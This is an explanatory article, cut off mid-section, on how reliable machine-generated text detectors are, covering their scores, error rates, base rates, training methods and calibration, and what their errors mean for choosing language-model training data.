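# How reliable machine-generated text detectors are as estimates of origin, and what their errors do to training data

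## What does a text detector report, and why use one to choose training data?

A machine-generated text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given passage. Teachers, publishers and website moderators use detectors to check work that people submit under their own names. A newer use is data curation, which means choosing which documents to keep, drop or repeat in a new language model's training data. Both uses rely on the same scores, but mistakes have quite different consequences in each.

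### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, based on the text so far. The program then selects a token using a separate rule, the decoding setting, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. For example, after "The cat slept on the", a model might give "mat" a probability of 0.50, "floor" 0.20, "sofa" 0.15, "roof" 0.10 and "moon" 0.05. The common decoding settings select from these words as follows.

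- Greedy choice takes the most probable token every time, here "mat".
- Beam search carries several candidate continuations forward in parallel and returns the one with the highest probability as a whole.
- Pure sampling draws at random from the probabilities as they stand, so "moon" turns up one time in twenty.
- Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw: a temperature of 0.5 lifts "mat" to about 0.77 and cuts "moon" to below 0.01.
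- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, so with k = 2 only "mat" and "floor" remain.
- Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, which for p = 0.8 means "mat", "floor" and "sofa".

One model can write very different prose under different settings. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue a news story about unicorns. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, and pure sampling produced gibberish. They blamed the gibberish on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often, and introduced nucleus sampling in response. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems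 have since largely abandoned beam search, while Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, describe greedy choice as still widely used. Someone who downloads a web page has no record of whether a model generated the text, or under which setting.

### Scores, labels and probabilities

At minimum, a detector should rank texts, giving higher scores to more machine-like ones. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained a detector that reached 0.986 on texts resembling its training data. It reached 0.943 on a harder test, with human text from four unfamiliar domains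 and machine text from a model absent from the training data. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score on a scale from 0 to 1 would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't show where to set the cutoff between human and machine text.

A yes/no label requires a threshold, the score above which a text counts as machine-written. *NormDetect* (2026) sets one for websites that want to flag machine-written posts, choosing it so that 0.1% of a pool of documents known to be human score above it. This step needs no machine-written text. *IdeaLens* (2026) uses the same method with 80,000 human documents and a target of 1%, and does not set a threshold if the expected number of false positives is below 25. Both papers then check the threshold on other human text, because a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the documents in one collection may flag many more in another.

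A probability of origin is a stronger claim than a ranking or a label. If a detector's scores are calibrated probabilities, about 80% of all texts that score 0.8 are machine-written. Many detectors return a number between 0 and 1 that is not calibrated. Drayson and colleagues call their detector's raw output "pseudo-probabilities". Machine text made up 71% of the detector's training data, which pushed the scores upward, and the best threshold was 0.8674. At that threshold, a text that scores 0.8 is classified as human, though most people would take the score to mean "probably a machine".

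Commercial tools add to the confusion by reporting percentages. According to *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a verdict of "98% AI-generated" could be a probability, a rescaled model score, a percentile within some reference collection, or the share of sentences that look machine-written.

### What a flag is worth

Once a detector has a threshold, it can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human-written text that it flags as machine-written, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. A false negative is a machine-written text that it does not flag, and the false-negative rate is the share of machine-written texts it does not flag. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, or one minus the false-negative rate.

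Neither rate means much without the other, because a detector can reach 100% sensitivity by flagging everything, or a false-positive rate of zero by flagging nothing. For this reason *AEyeDE* (2026), which proposes a detector, reports sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%. As long as some human texts score higher than some machine texts, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

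These rates all describe texts whose origin is known. A person looking at flagged texts doesn't know their origin and needs the precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. Precision depends on the base rate, the true share of machine-written texts in the collection.

Suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90% is run on 1,000 documents. If 20 of them are machine-written, a base rate of 2%, the detector flags 18 of those and about 10 of the 980 human ones, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. If the base rate is 50%, the same detector flags 450 of the 500 machine-written documents and 5 of the 500 human ones, so nearly every flag is right.

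| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written documents flagged | 18 of 20 | 450 of 500 |
| Human-written documents flagged | 9.8 of 980 | 5 of 500 |
| Precision | 65% | 99% |
| Machine-written share of the unflagged documents | 0.2% | 9.2% |

In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f,

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

A flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-written by s/f, which depends on the detector and here is 0.90/0.01 = 90. The starting odds depend on the collection. At a base rate of 2%, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 90:49, and at 50% it raises them from 1:1 to 90:1. Precision changes more with the base rate for weaker detectors. In Schnell's example, the precision of a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate drops from 95% to about 16% when the base rate falls from 50% to 1%.

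The bottom row of the table matters most to a curator who deletes every flagged document, because the new model will learn from the rest. When 2% of the documents are machine-written, the flags are unreliable, but the remaining text is almost free of machine writing because there was so little to begin with. When 50% are machine-written, the flags are excellent, but 9% of what remains is still machine-written. These results assume that the detector's two error rates stay the same across collections, which they often don't.

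### Why curators want to know the origin

The public web is the largest source of text for training language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about a quarter of the web's crawlable pages now contain text that a model wrote or edited. A developer who trains on a recent copy of the web therefore trains partly on the output of earlier models.

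The worry about training on machine-generated text is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early from late collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

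*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then reweight the die to match those rolls, the probability of a 2 becomes zero, and no later round of rolling and reweighting can bring it back. Ten rolls of a fair die leave out at least one face about 73% of the time. In text, the outcomes that go missing are unusual words, obscure facts and minority styles. Shumailov and colleagues point out that in a sample of M items, anything with a probability below 1/M will appear less than once on average. Models add further errors because they have limited capacity and training does not find the best possible fit.

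Researchers disagree about how much model collapse threatens real developers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. They argue that many of the prominent results come from experiments they consider unrealistic, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output and all earlier data is discarded. They do take the loss of rare material seriously. Their argument weakens the case for removing every machine-written page, as does the fact that leading developers deliberately add synthetic text to their training data. Developers still have reason to find out how much of a corpus is machine-written and to make sure that unusual human writing stays in.

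Either aim requires origin labels, which web pages lack. Drayson and colleagues note that earlier work on preventing collapse either trained models only on synthetic text or assumed that the experimenter knew which texts were synthetic. Nobody knows this for a web crawl, so they use a detector's score instead of a label.

### What an error costs

A single false positive can lead to a public accusation against a writer. In October 2026 the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. The Atlantic magazine then reported that Pangram, a commercial detector, had marked his entire story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the prize cleared him in November, after interviews and an analysis of the metadata of his drafts. His was one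 of several such cases that year, and NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that all the accused authors were nonwhite. One case cannot establish an error rate, but this one gives an idea of the harm a flag can do, and the evidence that settled it came from outside the text of the story.

A curator works on a much larger scale. Visokay and colleagues count an average of 1.59 billion pages with enough text to score in each crawl by Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. If a quarter of those pages were machine-written, the detector from the example above would flag about 12 million human pages and miss about 40 million machine-written ones. Interviewing 12 million authors would be impractical, and losing those pages would probably do the new model little harm if they were a random 1% of human writing.

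A detector's false positives may well not be random. If they are concentrated in one dialect, genre or group of writers, the filter removes the kind of rare material that a curator worried about model collapse wants to keep. A low false-positive rate across the whole corpus can therefore hide a large loss in one part of it. Unlike a prize jury, a curator doesn't have to decide whether each document is machine-generated, and can instead include high-scoring documents less often.

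### Texts with more than one author

Many texts involve both a person and a model, but the error rates above are calculated as if every text were either human-written or machine-written. Schnell describes a writer who drafts an essay alone and has a model correct the grammar, another who takes an outline from a model and writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument, gets a machine draft back and rebuilds it paragraph by paragraph. Anyone who prepares training data for a detector has to label such texts by some rule. The detector can then reproduce that rule very accurately even if the rule has little to do with what the detector's users want to know.

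Detection also depends on who edited the text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, cites an experiment by Artemova and colleagues on about 6,500 texts edited by experts. A human expert's edits made machine text less likely to be detected, but detectors did not classify text that a model had edited as human.

Some newer tools replace the two-way label with a finer one. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word for signs of AI editing, then combines the extent and heaviness of the editing into a measure that rises when a model edits a text further and falls when people rework machine output. But a middle category brings its own errors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on application essays that predate ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". GPTZero's false-positive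 rate rose about tenfold when the test also counted "mixed" as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts.

Before computing any error rate, a curator has to decide whether a page that a person wrote and a model polished counts as human or machine text. Visokay and colleagues count it as machine text, so their estimate of a quarter includes such pages.

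## How are detectors built and trained?

Developers build detectors in two main ways. For a supervised detector, they train a classifier on texts whose origin they know. A zero-shot detector uses an existing language model, without that training, to measure how predictable a text is, and treats high predictability as a sign of machine writing.

### Training a classifier on labelled text

Drayson and colleagues trained a supervised detector on labelled texts from the MAGE dataset. *MAGE* (2023) introduced the dataset because earlier tests of detectors had covered only particular subjects or language models.

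The human texts in the MAGE dataset come from ten sources, including Yelp reviews, news articles, short stories and scientific writing. MAGE's creators took about 1,000 texts from most of these sources and had 27 language models, known as generators, write a counterpart to each. Usually the generator continued the human text from its first 30 tokens. OpenAI's models also received prompts that gave a topic, such as a headline, and prompts that described the source. The generators range from small versions of Google's FLAN-T5 to GPT-3.5-Turbo and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026). All of them date from 2023 or earlier. The dataset has 154,078 human texts and 294,381 machine texts.

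MAGE uses 80% of its texts for training, 10% for validation (comparing versions of the detector and setting its threshold) and 10% for the final test. It adds human text to the validation and test portions to balance human and machine text, but leaves the training portion mostly machine-written.

The detector starts as an encoder, a language model that turns a whole passage into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. Drayson and colleagues added a classification head, a small layer that converts those numbers into a single value z, and then the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps z to a score between 0 and 1. They then fine-tuned the whole network, or continued its training on the new task. For each training text, the program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the detector's score for the correct label, and adjusts the network to reduce it. A machine text that scores 0.9 has a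 loss of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes cause the largest adjustments. The researchers also used label smoothing and temperature scaling, two techniques that reduce overconfidence in the scores. They trained for up to five passes through the data and kept the version that did best on the validation texts.

They then chose the threshold, 0.8674, that gave the highest macro-averaged F1 score on the validation texts. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and macro-averaging computes it separately for human and machine texts and weights the two scores equally. This procedure suits a collection with roughly equal numbers of human and machine texts, like the validation set. Unlike the thresholds in *NormDetect* and *IdeaLens*, this one does not fix the false-positive rate in advance.

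A filter for training data has to process huge amounts of text with little compute, so Drayson and colleagues considered only encoders with fewer than 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared three encoders on MAGE's ordinary test set and on the harder one with unfamiliar sources, where the machine text came from GPT-4.

| Encoder | AUROC, familiar sources and generators | AUROC, new sources and GPT-4 | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new |
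|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.982 | 0.846 | 94.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.971 | 0.817 | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| ModernBERT | 0.986 | 0.943 | 94.8% | 86.1% |

RoBERTa and ModernBERT perform almost identically on familiar text but very differently on new text, so the familiar test would have been a poor guide to which one to run on the web. Even ModernBERT, the best of the three detectors, mislabels 13.9% of the new texts, compared with 5.2% of the familiar ones. The harder test has only 1,562 texts, and it changes both the human sources and the generator, so we can't tell from it which change caused the extra errors. The best detector in the original MAGE experiments was similarly limited, catching 86.54% of the texts that a new model wrote in new domains.

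### Choosing harder examples

A classifier will use any difference between its two sets of examples, including differences that have nothing to do with origin. If a developer asks a language model for a thousand essays, the results may differ from a thousand human essays in topic, length and sophistication. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram, tries to remove these unrelated differences by pairing human and machine texts on the same subject.

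For each human document, the developers write a "mirror prompt" to have a model write a text with the same topic and length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gives the restaurant's name, the star rating and the number of words. For a student essay, they have the model suggest a suitable title and then write an essay with that title. They also delete openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", because otherwise the classifier would just learn to detect those.

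More data of this kind helped only up to a point. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples per domain, and even a million examples in total didn't raise it above 98%. Emi and Spero's explanation is that most examples are easy, so the detector soon classifies them correctly and they contribute almost nothing to further training. Pangram had a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, and used it to look for hard ones:

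1. Train a detector on a random sample of human documents and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human documents and find the false positives.
3. Pick up to 10,000 false positives per domain and generate a mirror of each.
4. Add these documents and their mirrors to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the detector stops improving.

This is called hard-negative mining, because human texts are the "negative" class and the procedure finds the ones the detector gets wrong. It cut the false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. Emi and Spero measured these rates on documents held out of training but drawn from the same pool, so the results are strong evidence that mining works on those sources, but weaker evidence about other kinds of web pages.

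### Grading the amount of editing

Neither "human" nor "AI" accurately describes a human draft that a model has revised. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) replace these two labels with a scale for how much of a text's final form is due to AI. They started from human reviews, stories, news and educational web articles written before the large language models of 2022. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote counterparts to these texts and also edited the originals, following instructions from a list of 303, such as "Make this more descriptive" and "Fix any grammatical mistakes in this text".

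The label for an edited text depends on how far the edit moved it from the original. One version of EditLens measures this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and takes the cosine distance d between the embeddings of the two texts. A distance of 0.03 or less counts as human and gets the label 0. A distance of 0.15 or more counts as fully machine-written and gets the label 1. Between those limits,

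label = (d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03),

so an edit with a distance of 0.09 gets the label 0.5. A second version uses the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original. In both cases, the original is available only for computing the label. The detector has to predict the label from the edited text alone.

The best EditLens models are fine-tuned versions of Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters. They divide the scale into four ordered grades, predict a probability for each grade, and report the average grade weighted by those probabilities. Two thresholds turn this number into the labels human, AI-edited and AI-generated. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) gives thresholds of 0.16 and 0.63 for a smaller version based on Meta's Llama. A detector that reads the raw words can learn patterns that nobody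 specified in advance, such as the frequency of "notably", which the same paper finds is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text.

On its own test set, EditLens chose the correct one of the three labels 90.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for an earlier Pangram detector. Its macro-averaged F1 dropped from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails and to 0.850 on text from a Llama model, both absent from its training data. Thai and colleagues also checked that EditLens's score responds specifically to AI editing. The score rose by 0.38 on average when a model edited human text, barely changed when a model edited machine text, and fell by 0.33 when human experts edited machine text.

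On a single scale, a human draft polished by a model and a machine draft reworked by a person can get the same score. Li, Sheng and colleagues separate these cases in *Beyond the Final Actor* by using four labels that record who created the text as well as who edited it.

Pangram has used the EditLens method in its commercial detector since Pangram 3.0 and has released smaller versions for anyone to download. The main one, which Visokay and colleagues call open Pangram, is a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Pangram's *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* lists only English as the model's language, but Visokay and colleagues ran the model on web pages in every language and estimated its error rates separately for English and non-English text.

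*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a false-negative rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916 for the current commercial version. These figures can't all describe the same pool of texts, because a detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.996.

Developers choose how light an edit can be before it counts. Thai and colleagues set their lower limit of 0.03 by reading examples and judging which edits left a text entirely human. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tests detectors on benchmarks that count any human text as AI prose once a model has edited it, even though the lightest edits in one benchmark change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram 4.1 ignores editing below a certain amount, so the paper leaves it out of that comparison.

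### Measuring predictability instead

Zero-shot detectors rest on what Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, describe as an assumption that human texts are more "surprising" than machine ones. The basic measure of surprise is perplexity. A language model goes through the text and computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

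perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ) ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability of the token that actually appears at position i. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. In an experiment by Dubois and colleagues, human texts had a perplexity of 14.32, while a Llama model's texts had 4.10 at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1.0, however, the same model's texts had 38.08, so the assumption does not always hold.

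Detectors that rely on perplexity alone also misclassify predictable human text as machine text. Emi and Spero give the example of the Declaration of Independence, which is highly predictable to language models because it is in their training data. Later methods therefore test whether a text is more predictable than a suitable alternative.

DetectGPT, as Emi and Spero describe it, compares a text with altered versions of itself. A second model rewrites small parts of the text, and the scoring model computes the probability of the original and of each altered version. Machine text tends to use wording that the scoring model already rates as probable, so most changes make it less probable. Changes to human text have a less consistent effect. The method is slow because each altered version must be scored separately, and Emi and Spero used 100 per text in their test.

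Fast-DetectGPT gets its alternatives from the scoring model's own probabilities. At each position, it keeps the preceding text as it is and considers the other tokens that could have come next. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, build on this score, which is

D = (log p(x) − μ) / σ.

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the actual text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the model draws every token afresh. In the earlier example, "The cat slept on the" continues with "mat" (probability 0.50), "floor" (0.20), "sofa" (0.15), "roof" (0.10) or "moon" (0.05). The average log-probability of a random draw is −1.33. "Mat" has a log-probability of −0.69, which is above average and pushes the score towards "machine", while "moon", at −3.00, pushes it towards "human".

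Across 5,400 pairs of human and machine texts, Guo and colleagues found that the score averaged 1.43 for machine text and about 0 for human text. They widened the gap by using only each text's least probable tokens, which raised the machine average to 2.18. They reason that people and models share many stock phrases, which dilute the signal.

Binoculars, from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), uses two similar language models. It divides the first model's surprise at the actual text by the surprise one would expect if the first model chose the tokens and the second model scored them:

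B = [ −(1/n) Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ) ] / [ −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v) ],

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The numerator is the logarithm of the perplexity. The denominator measures how hard this stretch of text is to predict in general.

Suppose the first model assigns the probabilities above to the word after "The cat slept on the", while the second assigns 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to the same five words. The denominator for this position is 1.36. If the text has "mat", the numerator is 0.69 and the ratio is 0.51. If it has "moon", the numerator is 3.00 and the ratio is 2.21. For a whole text, the detector averages the numerators and the denominators separately over all positions, then divides the first average by the second. A low score suggests machine writing, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) flags texts that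 score below 0.85.

The denominator can reverse the classification that perplexity alone would suggest. For example, a plain human text might have a numerator of 2.0 and a denominator of 2.0, while a machine text on an obscure subject might have 3.2 and 4.0. The machine text looks more human by perplexity, which is about 25 compared with 7 for the human text. But its Binoculars score is lower, at 0.8 compared with 1.0, so Binoculars flags only the machine text.

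### What each method needs to know about the generator

A supervised detector needs examples of output from the generator it is meant to detect, or from similar generators, but it doesn't need access to the generator's internals. Output from similar generators is sometimes enough. Emi and Spero tested their 2024 detector on seven openly available models that were absent from its training data, and it caught more than 99.6% of each model's texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

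A newly released model can still evade a detector. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) had several models write counterparts to 100 scientific abstracts from 2010. Shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of that model's abstracts as entirely human, although it classified all the human abstracts correctly. An updated Pangram did much better in May 2026, presumably because the company had added labelled GPT-5.4 text to its training data.

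A zero-shot detector needs no examples of the generator's writing, but its scoring model has to assign probabilities similar to the generator's. Ideally, the scoring model is the generator itself, but researchers use a substitute when the generator is unknown or its developer keeps its probabilities private. For example, Guo and colleagues used one older model, GPT-J, to score text from 16 generators, including GPT-5. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* speculates that substitution works because modern language models have nearly the same architecture and learn largely from the same web data.

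Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, running on a pair of Falcon models, detected only 15% of the machine-generated texts in the non-English portion of a multilingual benchmark. They used Binoculars only on English pages.

Even a zero-shot detector needs some text of known origin to set its threshold. Some methods combine the two approaches. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, record how surprise changes from one token to the next and compare the pattern with those in 300 human texts and their machine counterparts. Language models tend to follow a surprising token with a very predictable one, which is one clue that a text is machine-generated.

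A newer option is to ask a general-purpose language model whether a human or an AI wrote the text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* reports that the best closed models now match trained detectors. On 9,687 human documents, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one as AI-written and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. Running such a model on more than a billion web pages would cost far more than running a small encoder, so curators still mostly choose among the older methods. Of those, supervised detectors do better in recent comparisons. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* ranked seven detectors by accuracy at a fixed threshold and put Pangram first, with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT in the bottom three.

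### What the labels teach

A supervised detector learns the difference between two particular collections of text. If it could minimise its training loss perfectly, the odds it gave that a text x was machine-written would be

The odds that a text x in the training data is machine-generated are (share of machine texts in training / share of human texts in training) × (frequency of x among the machine texts / frequency of x among the human texts).

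A detector's estimates depend as much on the human texts in its training set as on the machine texts. Suppose that the set is half human and half machine, and that notices from town councils make up 2% of the machine texts and 0.1% of the human ones. If nothing else distinguishes the human notices from the machine ones, the detector will put the odds that a notice is machine-written at 20 to 1. If more text from council websites raises notices to 4% of the human half, the odds fall to 1 to 2, even though the generators haven't changed.

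In Pangram's early results, hard-negative mining reduced false positives about a hundredfold by changing which human documents, and which mirrors of them, were in the training set. When Emi and Spero left all email out of training, the detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in a public archive from the energy company Enron. After they retrained it with most of the archive included, it made no errors on 1,000 emails they had held back.

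The web is much more varied than any of these training sets. Visokay and colleagues ran two Pangram detectors on 20,100 control pages from before the spread of AI writing. Open Pangram flagged 1,593 (7.9%), while the commercial Pangram 4 flagged two. The detectors differ in more than their training data, so the human examples they were trained on may explain only part of the gap. The kind of page also matters. Compared with Binoculars, open Pangram produced fewer false positives on .edu and .gov sites and more on .com sites. This may be partly because EditLens's training data included educational web articles but little commercial writing apart from customer reviews.

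The age of the human text can also mislead a detector. Pangram and EditLens use human writing from before ChatGPT because later text might contain unlabelled machine writing. This keeps the labels clean, but all the human examples are then older than all the machine ones, so a detector could partly learn to tell old writing from new. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* does find higher false-positive rates on newer human text, though some of those texts may have been written with undisclosed help from a model.

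## When can a detector's score be read as a probability?

To define calibration exactly, let S be a detector's score, and let Y be 1 for a machine-written text and 0 for a human-written one. The detector is calibrated on a collection of texts if, for every score q that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = q) = q.

The probability on the left is for a text drawn at random from that collection, so a detector can be calibrated on student essays and badly miscalibrated on product reviews.

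### Measuring calibration

Few texts get exactly the same score, so researchers group texts into score ranges and compare the average score in each range with the share of its texts that are machine-written. Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts, half of them machine-written.

| Average score | Texts | Machine-written texts | Machine-written share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
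| 0.30 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots the fourth column against the first. The points for a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. Here the low scores are too low and the high scores are too high, a pattern known as overconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of texts in each range:

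ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |y_b − x_b|,

where n_b is the number of texts in range b, N is the total, x_b is the average score and y_b is the machine-written share. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.06.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the truth, (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)², so lower is better. A machine text that scores 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a human text with the same score adds 0.9025. If every text in the example has exactly the average score of its range, the Brier score is 0.124. It splits into two parts:

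Brier = Σ (n_b / N) (x_b − y_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) y_b (1 − y_b).

Replacing each score with the observed share of machine texts in its range would remove the first part, 0.004, which comes from miscalibration. The second part, 0.120, would remain because each range contains both human and machine texts.

Suppose another detector gives all 1,000 texts a score of 0.5. Half of them are machine-written, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. But it can't help a curator choose between documents. Its AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.89 for the detector in the table, and its Brier score is 0.25. In general, a detector that always returns the base rate b has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of b(1 − b).

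### Calibration in recent detectors

Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, trained detectors on passages from mathematical papers and published the full calibration figures. The table shows these figures for their text-based detector, on passages like its training data and on text from other benchmarks. The calculation gives human and machine texts equal weight.

| Score range | Average score, familiar texts | Machine share, familiar texts | Average score, external texts | Machine share, external texts |
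|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.05–0.2 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.2–0.35 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.35–0.5 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 0.5–0.65 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 0.65–0.8 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–0.95 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 0.95–1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Only 20% of the external texts that score around 0.73 are machine-written, and only 43% of those that score around 0.88. The expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between score and actual frequency across all texts, is still 0.043 because the detector gives most texts a score near 0 or 1, where it is usually right. For the average to be that low, at most about a tenth of the texts can have scored between 0.5 and 0.95. The errors in that range matter little to a curator who deletes only texts that score above 0.95, but a good deal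 to one who uses the scores as weights.

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports even lower errors for probes, simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. Their ECE was 0.000 to 0.010 on four parts of the DetectRL benchmark, compared with 0.002 to 0.033 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The paper calls this a small-scale analysis and reports only averages, which could hide gaps like those in the table above.

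PAN, which runs shared tasks in text forensics, ranks detectors partly by their Brier score. The leaderboard of *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) lists 24 teams, whose detectors had to classify essays, news and fiction. To make the task harder, PAN had told the language models to imitate particular human authors. PAN subtracts the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better, and averages the result with four other measures. One of these, C@1, is a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize unanswered cases. A score of exactly 0.5 counts as no answer and earns the average accuracy of the remaining answers. The winning system got 0.984 on the Brier measure and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the human texts.

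Further down the leaderboard, a good Brier result is weaker evidence of calibration. One system flagged every human text and still got 0.827. Its F1 score implies that about 83% of the test texts were machine-written. If so, a detector that returned 0.83 for every text would have got about 0.86, higher than five of the 24 teams. Seven teams have identical results for the Brier measure and C@1, as happens when a detector returns only zeros and ones. The squared error is then 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the Brier measure equals accuracy and contains no information about calibration. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) keeps the same measures.

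### Why classifiers are overconfident

Drayson and colleagues assumed that their detector would be poorly calibrated, as they say all modern neural networks are. They cite *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues, which found that the deep networks of the time were more accurate than the small networks of the 1990s but much worse calibrated. The paper linked the problem to larger networks and weaker regularisation (penalties that keep a network's weights small).

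The training loss partly explains why detectors' scores are overconfident. Once a detector classifies nearly all its training texts correctly, it can still reduce the loss by making z, the value it converts into a score, more extreme. A machine text with z = 3 scores 0.953 and has a loss of 0.049. Doubling z to 6 raises the score to 0.998 and cuts the loss to 0.002, although the detector had already classified the text correctly. The detector still misclassifies some new texts, and it now gives them scores close to 0 or 1.

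### Rescaling the scores

Label smoothing is meant to reduce overconfidence during training by replacing the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme ones. Drayson and colleagues set the amount of smoothing to 0.1, which in the usual two-class formula gives targets of 0.05 and 0.95. For a machine text, raising z above 2.94 then increases the loss. But the same smoothing applies to every text, so even an ideal detector trained this way would give an unmistakable machine text a score of only 0.95.

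Three other methods leave the trained detector unchanged. They use labelled texts that were not in the training set to fit a function that converts the detector's scores to new ones.

Temperature scaling divides z by a single number T before computing the score, the same operation as temperature in text generation. With T = 2, the score of a text with z = 3 drops from 0.953 to 0.818. A score of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, so it stays at 0.5 for any T. Temperature scaling can make scores less extreme, but it can't correct a detector whose scores all lean towards "machine".

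Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and c, and computes the score from az + c, where z is the detector's raw output. Changing c moves all the scores up or down, so the method can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. It works well only if the true share of machine-generated texts at each value of z roughly follows an S-shaped curve.

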